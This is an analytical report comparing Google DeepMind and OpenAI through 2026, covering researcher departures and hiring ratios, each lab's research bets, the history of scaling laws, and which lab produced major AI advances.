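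Dean had been at Google for 27 years. He co-founded Google Brain in 2011, and with Sanjay Ghemawat he built much of the software infrastructure Google still runs on. After the 2023 merger, Google made him chief scientist and put him in charge of its most important AI projects, beginning with the models that became Gemini. He and Ghemawat left with Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals and Le had written an influential 2014 paper with Sutskever, who later left Google to help found OpenAI. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

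These moves affect the race between the two labs differently. When Shazeer joined OpenAI, it gained a leader from Google, along with whatever he remembers of Google's methods. Jumper's move helped Anthropic and hurt Google's position against OpenAI only indirectly. Discovery Loop is less of a loss because Google is a founding investor, supplies its computing, and plans to collaborate with it on research into machine learning systems. If the startup finds a better way to automate research, Google will probably be among the first to hear of it.

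People have also moved from OpenAI to Google. Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's startup, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and joined Google DeepMind in August, according to Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026). Keenable compiled about 50 moves between frontier labs that the press had reported since January 2025. The most common route was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14 moves, including that of Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence unit. Six people went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, four of them in June 2026. The count covers only people prominent enough to make the news, but it shows that OpenAI had its own wave of losses a year before Google did.

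### Why people leave, and the mood of those who stay

Researchers leave partly for money. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), three current and two former DeepMind employees said that rivals had offered large amounts of cash, and that people also wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Alphabet has been public since 2004, so its shares are unlikely to multiply in the same way. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that top researchers also weigh access to computing power, a lab's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly.

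But Google can offer researchers publicly traded stock, which a private company can't. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had given AI researchers large stock packages that they could turn into cash, sometimes within months. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the January 2026 departures from Thinking Machines, including Zoph's, "have more to do with money than otherwise". One engineer told Nolan that Google also used big bonuses to keep some of its staff.

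Money does not explain why people became more willing to leave in 2026. DeepMind employees said falling behind had hurt morale and the effort to catch up had worn people out. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Others disliked how the lab had changed. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products for Google. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind also began in 2025 to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, which made the lab less attractive to scientists who wanted to publish. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing its research.

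Google's military work gave some people another reason to leave. Alex Turner resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement, after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. He had campaigned internally for months and tried to win Dean's support. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, wrote publicly that the contract's restrictions were "meaningless weasel words" and that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of the lab's decision.

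The union drive in London comes from the same dispute, although anger had been building since Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. FutureSearch says roughly 300 staff are involved. Nolan calls the drive the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier lab. Google offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, but the two sides have disagreed even about which employees the union would represent. A Google spokesperson said that the process was at an early stage and that the company would negotiate in good faith.

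A union could make it harder for Google to ignore its staff's views on defence contracts. It is unlikely to affect Gemini's quality unless the dispute drives away many more researchers. Researchers who object to military work have little reason to move to OpenAI, which signed a similar Pentagon agreement, and more reason to choose Anthropic, which did not.

Turnover also causes problems whoever leaves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes rely on trust and on teams that stay together for long periods. Departures can interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues, and force labs to pay repeatedly for the same small group of people.

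### Counting arrivals and departures

Zeki Data, a British data company, has produced the best available figures on ordinary researchers, which Nolan reported in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 research scientists, machine learning engineers and people in similar jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. For each lab, it divided the number of people who joined by the number who left.

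| Lab | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023); about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |

DeepMind is still growing, but it now gains only two people for every one it loses. Its share of hires for such jobs fell most in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic hired a quarter of the people who had left DeepMind over the previous year, while Meta hired 21% and OpenAI 14%. Anthropic was already hiring top engineers from both labs a year earlier, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025).

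The ratio of hires to departures is easy to misread because it depends on how fast a lab is growing as well as on how many people leave. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and loses 100 in a year. To end the year with 1,100, it must hire 200 people, which gives a ratio of 2. To double in size, it must hire 1,100, which gives a ratio of 11, even though the same share of staff left.

OpenAI has a higher ratio of hires to departures than DeepMind, but the two labs may well be losing staff at similar rates, with OpenAI hiring much faster. If OpenAI's research staff grew by 97% in 2025, in line with its average, a ratio of 5.7 means that the number who left was roughly a fifth of its staff at the start of the year. The same calculation for DeepMind, with 27% growth and a ratio of 2, gives about 27%. But DeepMind's growth has probably slowed since its early years, which would make the true share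 smaller.

This would also explain how Google could tell Axios that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. A lab's ratio can fall because it hires fewer people, even if departures don't rise. The two labs' figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's covers a whole year, before its 2026 exits, while Zeki compiled DeepMind's latest figure in August, partway through the quarter and just after a bad summer.

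DeepMind has probably gained specialists in large language and multimodal models, the fields behind Gemini, although Zeki also reported a net loss in these fields. Zeki based this on shares, as these specialists made up 19.2% of those who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. But more people joined than left. At two hires per departure, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

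The losses are clearer in the AlphaFold team. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 authors it counted on the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July that the lab had also moved most of the original authors to other work, often Gemini, during the previous year.

### Whether departures predict decline

Besides writing code, star researchers give a lab their judgment about which ideas to pursue, their experience running enormous experiments, and their ability to attract other scientists, according to Axios. It would be reasonable to expect a lab that loses many of them to fall behind.

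Mike Frantzen tested this expectation statistically, using 157 frontier model releases and 171 personnel moves and comparing labs with others in the same tier. According to FutureSearch, labs that had lost more of their senior people tended to release stronger models afterwards than comparable labs did. He explained this by saying that everyone recruits from the winners. He thinks the lasting parts of a lab are its training stack (the software and methods it uses to train models) and the hundreds of mid-career people whose names never reach the press.

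This does not mean that losing people helps a lab, or even that it does no harm, because a lab's strength may cause both the departures and the good models that come later. Imagine two labs with equally good released models. The first lab's next model is on course to improve by 10 points, and the second lab's by 6. Rivals hear about this and hire six senior people from the first lab but only two from the second. If each departure reduces a lab's improvement by half a point, the first lab improves by 7 points and the second by 5, so the lab that lost more people still improves more, even though each departure hurt it.

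Comparing labs within a tier removes only part of this problem, because recruiters often know more about a lab than can be learned from its released models. Also, a model that comes out three months after a researcher leaves is still largely that researcher's work, so an analysis of the next few releases can miss most of the damage. Frantzen's result is good evidence against predicting a lab's decline from a list of famous names who have left, but it doesn't show how much better the lab would have been if they had stayed.

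Epoch AI's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August, 11 months after Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced that they were leaving. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November, but OpenAI passed it within a month with GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155, and reached almost 159 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. By then OpenAI had also lost many researchers to Meta. New people had had enough time to plan and train several models, so OpenAI had clearly replaced its former leaders well enough to stay at the frontier. Its rapid hiring must have helped.

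Google's case is harder to interpret because its troubles began before most of its leaders left. Gemini 3.5 Pro had already missed its June date when Dean and Vinyals resigned, and employees gave frustration at being behind as one reason for the departures. The decline therefore seems to have caused departures, the opposite of what Frantzen described. A count of exits isn't enough to tell whether a lab is ahead or behind, because rivals hire from leading labs and people also leave labs that are losing.

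Gemini still rose in the rankings after the August departures. Google released Argon to the general public on October 13, and it debuted ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to FutureSearch. On October 28 Artificial Analysis ranked a newer model, Carbon, first, although only selected users could try it. Google lost first place again within about three weeks. DeepMind could therefore finish and release a very large model without the three people who had led Gemini. Kavukcuoglu, who had overseen the work for more than a year, provided continuity.

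It does not show that DeepMind can do without the departed leaders for good. Pretraining for Gemini 4 began in late July, after Shazeer had left but before Dean and Vinyals did. A lab settles most of a model's design before pretraining begins, so the departed leaders probably shaped many of the design choices. But they were also in charge when Gemini fell behind on coding, so their presence did not guarantee success.

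If Frantzen is right about where a lab's lasting strength lies, the figures on ordinary researchers are probably more useful for judging the two labs than the famous names. Those figures favour OpenAI, which has been adding people much faster, though from a smaller base. FutureSearch expected only one of Google's fifteen or so most senior technical leaders to leave by February 2027, so further senior exits may be few. The first Gemini generation designed wholly under Kavukcuoglu, without Shazeer, Dean or Vinyals, will be a better test of what Google lost than Gemini 4 was.

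## How each lab chooses its research bets

DeepMind used to spread its effort over many separate projects, while OpenAI put most of its into one general language model after early versions improved with size. Since 2023 each lab has concentrated on a single family of its own general models. The labs still differ in how much they explore beyond those models and in what they think today's systems lack.

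### Two ways of choosing

DeepMind usually started from a hard problem where success was easy to measure, such as winning at Go or predicting protein structures that could be compared with experimental results. A team tried different methods, often based on reinforcement learning, and the lab spent heavily on a method only after it had begun to work. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) attributed this approach to DeepMind's belief that AGI would need several abilities, such as exploration and long-term memory, and that its researchers would have to invent an algorithm for each, with the mammalian brain as a guide. In this view, more compute would help them find these algorithms and then scale them up. Branwen guessed that the programme would take another decade or two.

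OpenAI's early projects were varied too, but its researchers concluded from them that existing methods could achieve much more at a larger scale. They trained a program to play Dota with existing reinforcement learning methods, which many people had thought had no chance, by running them at a large enough scale. "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out," Brockman said. OpenAI took the same approach with text. It started with a simple method, made the model bigger, checked that it had improved as expected, and repeated the process. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and still learned only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

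OpenAI could plan these steps because its researchers had found a regular relation between compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Branwen used this version of it:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give about 1.24, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by roughly a tenth.

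The formula does not predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's particular abilities. OpenAI therefore had to pay for the model without knowing what it would be able to do.

DeepMind's way of choosing projects was badly suited to an expensive project like GPT-3. Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind researcher, pointed out in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (2023) that GPT-3 had no target to reach and did not "solve" anything the way AlphaFold solved protein folding. Relatively few of its authors came from elite academic machine learning, where reviewers often dismiss engineering work for "lack of novelty". Godwin thought a lab that judged itself by papers in top journals was unlikely to spend a fortune on a project that might never produce one. He was writing with hindsight, after ChatGPT's success, but his explanation fits DeepMind's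 best-known projects.

### Whether conviction was OpenAI's advantage

Branwen asked why Google Brain and DeepMind had not built GPT-3 first, since they had the hardware, the budgets and the people. Training GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million and took only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, a single DeepMind program for playing Go. Branwen concluded that OpenAI's rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", because Google Brain was too practical and short-term to gamble on scale and DeepMind did not believe that scale would be enough. Sutskever had similarly said that the ideas existed in the early days of neural networks, but people also needed data, compute and the conviction that the combination would work.

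This explains Google's choice better than it explains OpenAI's success. Google could easily have afforded to build GPT-3, so a lack of money cannot have stopped it. OpenAI had to create a for-profit arm and attract investment from Microsoft before it could act on its researchers' beliefs.

The two labs also had different amounts to lose. As Branwen noted, OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods, so it would have had little to regret if scaling had failed. DeepMind was ahead with its approach and had secure funding. A lab that expects to come second can reasonably take a one-in-four gamble that the leader would refuse. The two labs might therefore have made different bets even if they had agreed on the odds, and what Branwen called conviction may partly have been a result of OpenAI's weaker position.

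The first of Branwen's two main predictions in 2020 was that larger models would keep improving. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* objected that enthusiasts' only evidence was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. That was a fair criticism at the time, but it no longer holds, because several more generations of larger and better models have followed.

The second prediction was that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen could still find no comparable model close to its size. DeepMind followed about a year and a half after GPT-3, in December 2021, with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-3's 175 billion. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was much more accurate than existing models of its kind on many tasks, especially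 questions about science and the humanities, and about equal to them in logic and mathematics. By May 2022, when Branwen returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, both of Google's labs were prioritising scaling.

Google was convinced it should train large models well before it was willing to sell them. When Branwen wrote an essay on the subject in 2022, Google still did not let the public use its best models. Branwen expected this to continue because large companies were too afraid of bad publicity, but later called this the "most important wrong prediction" in the essay. ChatGPT came out six months after the essay and frightened Google into competing.

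Gemini's success weakens the conviction argument as a way to predict which lab will lead. The 2020 essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Once OpenAI had shown that scaling worked, Google no longer needed unusual faith to try it, and its money and chips became an advantage again. Conviction gave OpenAI a head start that was very valuable because OpenAI used it to build a business, but Google still took the lead in released models in late 2025.

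The research firm SemiAnalysis nevertheless revived the argument in August 2026. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that Gemini's core problem had always been "a fundamental lack of conviction", and put Google's chance of reaching the top again at zero. Their best evidence was that Google was selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, and had no way to get them back for DeepMind. They also blamed a slow and timid culture.

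Twelve weeks later Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) that Gemini researchers, who had stuck the SemiAnalysis article on their desks for motivation, then asked the firm to retract it. The agency was recounting a Financial Times interview with Kavukcuoglu, who said Google had never hesitated about competing at the frontier.

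The failed forecast shows how easily people judge a lab's conviction by whether it is winning. Chip sales are better evidence of conviction, because outsiders can observe them before they know how the next model turns out. But they are also ambiguous, since a company that is confident in its own models may still want the revenue from selling chips to a competitor.

### Both labs move to the middle

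After the 2023 merger, DeepMind adopted much of OpenAI's original strategy. According to Branwen, this included dropping the research behind Gato, a single network trained for many kinds of task, such as playing games and controlling robots, when Pichai wanted a rival to ChatGPT. DeepMind has since moved away from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold and nuclear fusion, and now uses one general approach for both science and products, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026).

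OpenAI, in turn, moved closer to DeepMind's speciality, reinforcement learning. It had always done some, but from 2024 it used the technique on a large scale to teach language models to reason. Both labs had a reason to look beyond model size. Around the release of Gemini 2.0, The Decoder reported that Vinyals, then one of Gemini's leaders, had compared enlarging models to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a massive difference and ten more after seven hours make none.

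Branwen's formula shows the same effect. Starting from GPT-3, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.18, the second by 0.16 and the third by a little under 0.15. Each increase costs about ten times as much as the one before unless computing gets cheaper. Later gains may still be worth the price, since a small fall in loss can bring a large new ability. But labs have a growing incentive to look for other ways to improve their models.

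### What Google is betting on

In two November 2026 interviews, with the Financial Times and on DeepMind's own podcast, Kavukcuoglu explained how Google now chooses among ideas. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) describes both. He compared the process to a funnel. Many researchers explore algorithms, network designs and training methods, and those that work go into Gemini. While one team builds the current version, others work on the next two. Each generation follows at least a year of research, during which Google may release six other models.

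"Gemini" is the name of a product line more than a design. Kavukcuoglu said its architecture had changed in the past six months and in the six months before that, and he expects Google to be using a different one in five years. The team reassembles the model from the latest results each time. Schock (2026) likewise reports in *Deepmind* that each generation is a hand-built one-off rather than a finished recipe.

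Channelling research into Gemini lets Google explore without running dozens of unrelated programmes, but it also favours ideas that improve Gemini. A new training method can show its value that way, but AlphaFold could not have, because it predicted protein structures and did nothing for a chatbot. Exploratory research also needs people, and reassigning scientists to Gemini, as DeepMind did with some of the AlphaFold authors, leaves fewer to do it.

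Google also uses its products to find research problems. The podcast's host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked Kavukcuoglu whether connecting Gemini to maps, email and restaurant bookings distracted researchers from working on intelligence itself. He answered that a model that can solve extremely difficult mathematics but cannot book a table is not yet general. Users show researchers weaknesses they had not thought to look for. But as DeepTech深科技 points out, having many users does not guarantee useful training feedback. A holiday plan, for example, is much harder to grade than code, which a test can check automatically.

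Google's leaders have also said more than OpenAI's about what language models lack. Hassabis has named long-term memory, hierarchical planning and the ability to come up with new hypotheses, and he has long favoured world models. In December 2025 he said on DeepMind's podcast that the lab put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that AGI would probably need both. By May 2026 he was more confident, and told Axios that AGI might be four years away or less. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed this to his growing belief that the industry had found the right technical path.

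Vinyals described a similar agenda in a June 2026 interview, published by Z Finance as *对话Gemini负责人*. He argued that language models had already absorbed most of what people have written down, but that AI had hardly begun to use the different kind of knowledge in images and video. He thought memory might be the next big change after reasoning, perhaps as a store of files about each user. He considered the ability to keep learning from their own experience the most important thing models still lacked.

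Neither man now runs Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu acknowledged to the Financial Times that Hassabis's attention had moved away from frontier language models. Kavukcuoglu shares some of their interests. He said that AI can already make a convincing video of falling water, but that engineers also need it to get the speed and pressure right. But he seems to regard such accuracy as something to add to models like Gemini, whereas his former doctoral supervisor, Yann LeCun, thinks language models are the wrong foundation.

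### What OpenAI is betting on

OpenAI's main long-term bet is on building an AI system that can do research. In October 2025, Altman and chief scientist Pachocki announced internal goals of building a system with the ability of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike DeepMind's old list of missing abilities, this plan does not require OpenAI to guess in advance which ideas are missing, because a good enough AI researcher could look for them. The plan does assume that today's methods are enough to build that researcher.

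OpenAI has a portfolio as well. Mark Chen, who leads its research, told the journalist Ashlee Vance in late 2025 that he and Pachocki reviewed about 300 projects every month or two and ranked them to decide which would get computing power. He also admitted that two years of concentrating on reasoning had made the lab weaker at pretraining, and said they had spent the previous six months rebuilding that strength. He said pretraining had not reached its limits.

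OpenAI had made its name by scaling up pretraining, but it let that skill decline while it pursued the next idea. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues told their clients that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, more than a year after OpenAI began rebuilding its pretraining.

### Google puts coding second

Google made a similar mistake with coding in summer 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling coding agents, so it was clear that coding mattered. Google did a deal with the coding startup Windsurf that July to build its own agent. But Nolan suggests that Google seems to have missed how soon coding ability would matter to people who do not write code. Anthropic built Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for office workers, on the same technology as its programming tool Claude Code.

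Putting search and chat first was a reasonable choice at the time, because ChatGPT, unlike a rival's coding tool, threatened Google's main source of income. When Gemini 3 succeeded that November, the choice appeared to have worked. Google tends to look to its products for research problems, which may have made the mistake more likely, because people who use search and maps seldom ask for help with a large codebase.

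The consequences became visible in 2026, when Google missed its deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and, according to Kan and colleagues, quietly cancelled it. One engineer told Nolan that by the time a lab notices such a gap, it has lost several months, and "then it also becomes political". Another engineer said that coding was in "big focus" inside the lab by August.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in late November that Google had made the right bets six or seven months earlier, in April or May. He was talking about Gemini 4 as a whole, not coding specifically, so his remark dates the change of course only roughly. Google unveiled Argon on September 30, and three more models followed within about 50 days. The last, Neon, beat the best Claude and GPT models on some agent tasks. Kavukcuoglu said it had brought record daily use of Antigravity, Google's coding product, but he gave no numbers.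 Google therefore took nine or ten months to change direction and about six more to release competitive models.

If Kavukcuoglu's dates are right, the August reorganisation cannot have caused the recovery, because Google made the important decisions while Hassabis was still chief executive. But Kavukcuoglu has an interest in presenting the recovery as the result of a steady strategy, and he was overseeing Gemini's development for at least part of the period when coding was a lower priority. According to the Financial Times interview, some of the improvement also came from AI systems that help with research.

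### OpenAI's code red and its side projects

Altman's code red of December 1, 2025 looks like a much faster correction. *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) describes it as the highest of OpenAI's three alert levels. Altman knew that Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT's models on public tests and that Google had far more money. The Wall Street Journal reported that he postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

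GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, and OpenAI soon passed Google on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI owed this quick recovery mostly to earlier research, since training a frontier model takes longer than ten days and Altman had already promised staff a new model in his memo. The alert may have improved the product and hurried the release. It didn't hold up advertising for long, as OpenAI introduced ads about two months later.

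OpenAI's cuts went further in 2026. In March Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, told staff to stop letting side projects distract them from coding and business customers, the Wall Street Journal reported. The same month, half a year after launching an app for Sora, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to close Sora, which used a great deal of computing power and had little to do with the coding tools companies were paying for. But closing it meant giving up a large video product just when Vinyals was describing video as the great untapped source of knowledge. OpenAI said that Sora's researchers would keep simulating the physical world for robotics, so it has kept some of the research, but it has lost the product's users and much of the pressure to improve that came from them.

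It is too early to say whether OpenAI will have to reverse these cuts. GPT-6 Astra was a strong model, but OpenAI had started its pretraining repairs well before it closed Sora. GPT-6.2's cool reception also shows that concentrating on core products does not guarantee a popular one. If video turns out to matter, OpenAI would probably need more than a year to catch up, judging by its experience with coding and pretraining.

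### Breadth or concentration

A lab should decide whether to spread or concentrate its compute based on how much compute it needs to tell whether an idea works. Suppose a lab has 12 units of compute and six ideas, exactly one of which will work.

- If an idea needs 2 units to prove itself, the lab can try all six and is certain to find the right one.
- If an idea needs all 12 units, the lab can try only one and has a one-in-six chance. Spreading the compute would find nothing.
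- If half a unit is enough to show which idea is promising, the lab can test all six for 3 units and put the other 9 into the winner.

OpenAI's bet on language worked because small models were cheap to train and their results predicted how the loss of larger ones would fall. Google uses its funnel to try to make every idea testable in this way, and Chen regularly ranks projects for the same reason. The method fails for ideas that look useless at small scale, such as GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. GPT-2 had shown little sign of that ability, and OpenAI found it only because the company was enlarging the model anyway.

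Nobody knows which case fits the abilities that Hassabis and Vinyals consider missing. Concentration would look like the better strategy if the next decisive advance came from a larger training run or from an automated researcher built with present methods. OpenAI would also benefit if gains in small experiments continued to carry over to full-sized models, because it could then cut weak projects early without losing much.

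Google's broad approach would look better if the advance began in a team that was not working on the main model and rivals then had to copy it. Good examples would be a model that keeps learning after its training has ended, or one that can calculate the pressure of falling water accurately enough for an engineer to rely on the result. The method would also have to reach Gemini before it reached GPT, since Google has lost the benefit of its own ideas before. Kavukcuoglu's forecast of a different architecture within five years is too loose a test, because a series of small changes to the current architecture could fulfil it.

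## Which lab produced the major advances so far

Google's researchers invented more of the ideas behind today's AI than OpenAI's did, but OpenAI was more often the first to turn an idea into a product. Credit for an advance can go to whoever invented it, whoever first made it work at scale, or whoever first released it to users, and these are often different organisations.

### Twelve advances

| Date | Advance | Inventor | First at scale | First shipped | Months until the other lab matched it |
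|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a champion-level Go program | DeepMind | DeepMind | Never a product | 37 (OpenAI's Dota program) |
| January 2017 | Sparse mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each word | Google Brain | Google, June 2020 | OpenAI, March 2023 (GPT-4, by press reports) | 33 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | Google, June 2017 (translation) | Google, October 2019 (search) | 12 (first GPT) |
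| June 2017 | Learning from human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind together | OpenAI, January 2022 (InstructGPT) | OpenAI, January 2022 | 8 (DeepMind's Sparrow) |
| June 2018 | GPT series | OpenAI | OpenAI, May 2020 (GPT-3) | OpenAI, June 2020 | 19 (Gopher) |
| January 2020 | First scaling laws for language models | OpenAI | OpenAI, May 2020 (GPT-3) | OpenAI, June 2020 | 22 (Chinchilla) |
| January 2020 | Chat assistant based on a large language model | Google (Meena) | Google, May 2021 (LaMDA) | OpenAI, November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 4 (Google's Bard) |
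| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | DeepMind | DeepMind | DeepMind, July 2021 | No equivalent |
| June 2021 | Models that write code | Several groups | OpenAI (Codex) | OpenAI with GitHub, June 2021 | 7 (DeepMind's AlphaCode) |
| March 2022 | Corrected scaling laws | DeepMind | DeepMind (Chinchilla) | Unclear | Unknown |
| February 2024 | Models that can read a million tokens (word pieces) at once | Several groups | Google (Gemini 1.5) | Google, February 2024 | 14 (GPT-4.1) |
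| September 2024 | Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | Several groups | OpenAI (o1) | OpenAI, September 2024 | 3 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |

An advance qualifies for the table if one of the two labs was first to invent it, scale it up or ship it before the end of 2025. Other frontier labs must also have later built it into their main models, or it must have solved a problem that specialists had worked on for decades. The last column gives the time from the first lab's public result at scale to the other lab's first comparable result, even if that result was worse. For chat assistants, it instead gives the time from ChatGPT to Bard, because Google had built an assistant earlier but kept it in-house.

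Google's labs invented six of the twelve major advances, OpenAI invented two, and they invented one together. Several groups share the credit for the other three. But OpenAI was the first to ship seven as products, while Google was the first to ship three.

Other reasonable rules would change the score. AlphaGo and AlphaFold qualify only because they solved long-standing problems, and without them Google has four inventions instead of six. GPT-3 counts as two of OpenAI's first releases, once for the GPT series and once for the scaling laws, and a stricter count would merge them. Counting image generators would help OpenAI, whose DALL-E came out 16 months before Google's Imagen. Three of Google's six inventions came from Google Brain and other Google teams, so DeepMind's own record before the merger is only about as long as OpenAI's.

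Any such rule also leaves out work done by everyone else. For example, the attention mechanism central to the transformer came from a group at the University of Montreal in 2014.

The two labs now catch up with each other much faster than they used to. The five delays in the last column that began before 2021 averaged about 25 months, and the five that began later averaged about 7. These figures are rough, since Bard was clearly worse than ChatGPT and DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public. But the drop is large, and it makes sense, because both labs now build the same kind of model and can test each other's products on the day they come out.

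Learning from human preferences is the hardest advance to credit to one lab, because researchers from both worked on the 2017 experiment. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A network learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high predicted scores. This took only about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Jan Leike of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who both worked on the 2017 experiment, later worked at Anthropic.

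Reasoning models also grew out of work at both Google and OpenAI. Google Brain researchers reported in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train a model, o1, to find useful steps by itself. On a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single attempt, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

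### What DeepMind corrected in OpenAI's scaling law

A lab with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against the amount of training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a lab that doubles one must halve the other.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the best balance between model size and training text for a given amount of compute. They found that the number of parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.73, so a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on the same amount of text.

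In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and got a different answer. They found that N and D should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They also fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the loss that no model can get below, the middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss added by having too little text. For Gopher the middle term is 0.05 and the last is 0.25, so Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind tested the idea with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla's two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and its total loss is 1.94,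 compared with 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most of the tasks DeepMind tried.

OpenAI was right that loss falls predictably with compute, but wrong about how to allocate that compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the causes that later researchers found for this error. Kaplan's team at OpenAI used small models, did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and gave every run the same warm-up period (the early phase in which training gradually speeds up). These choices distorted the trend, and the error grew as labs extrapolated to bigger models.

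DeepMind made Gopher too large for the amount of data it was trained on, the same mistake OpenAI had made with GPT-3. DeepMind then found the error and published it, so OpenAI could use the correction at once. Outsiders don't know how soon it did, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its main models, starting with GPT-4.

### How much progress came from a few ideas

Ho and colleagues estimated that a lab in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute to train a language model to a given level than it would have needed with the methods of 2012. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find out which ideas this gain in algorithmic efficiency came from.

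The researchers first took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain over the LSTM, an older kind of network, was a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

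Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to a large 2023 model gave a 352-fold advantage. Finally, they calculated that switching from OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's would give a lab a 3.7-fold gain at the same scale.

With the smaller improvements, the total gain was about 3,360 times. The transformer and the corrected scaling law account for 88% of this, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Because the gains multiply, these percentages compare logarithms (352 × 3.7 is about 1,300, and the logarithm of 1,300 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360). Gundlach and colleagues do not divide the credit among labs, but Google invented the transformer and DeepMind corrected the scaling law.

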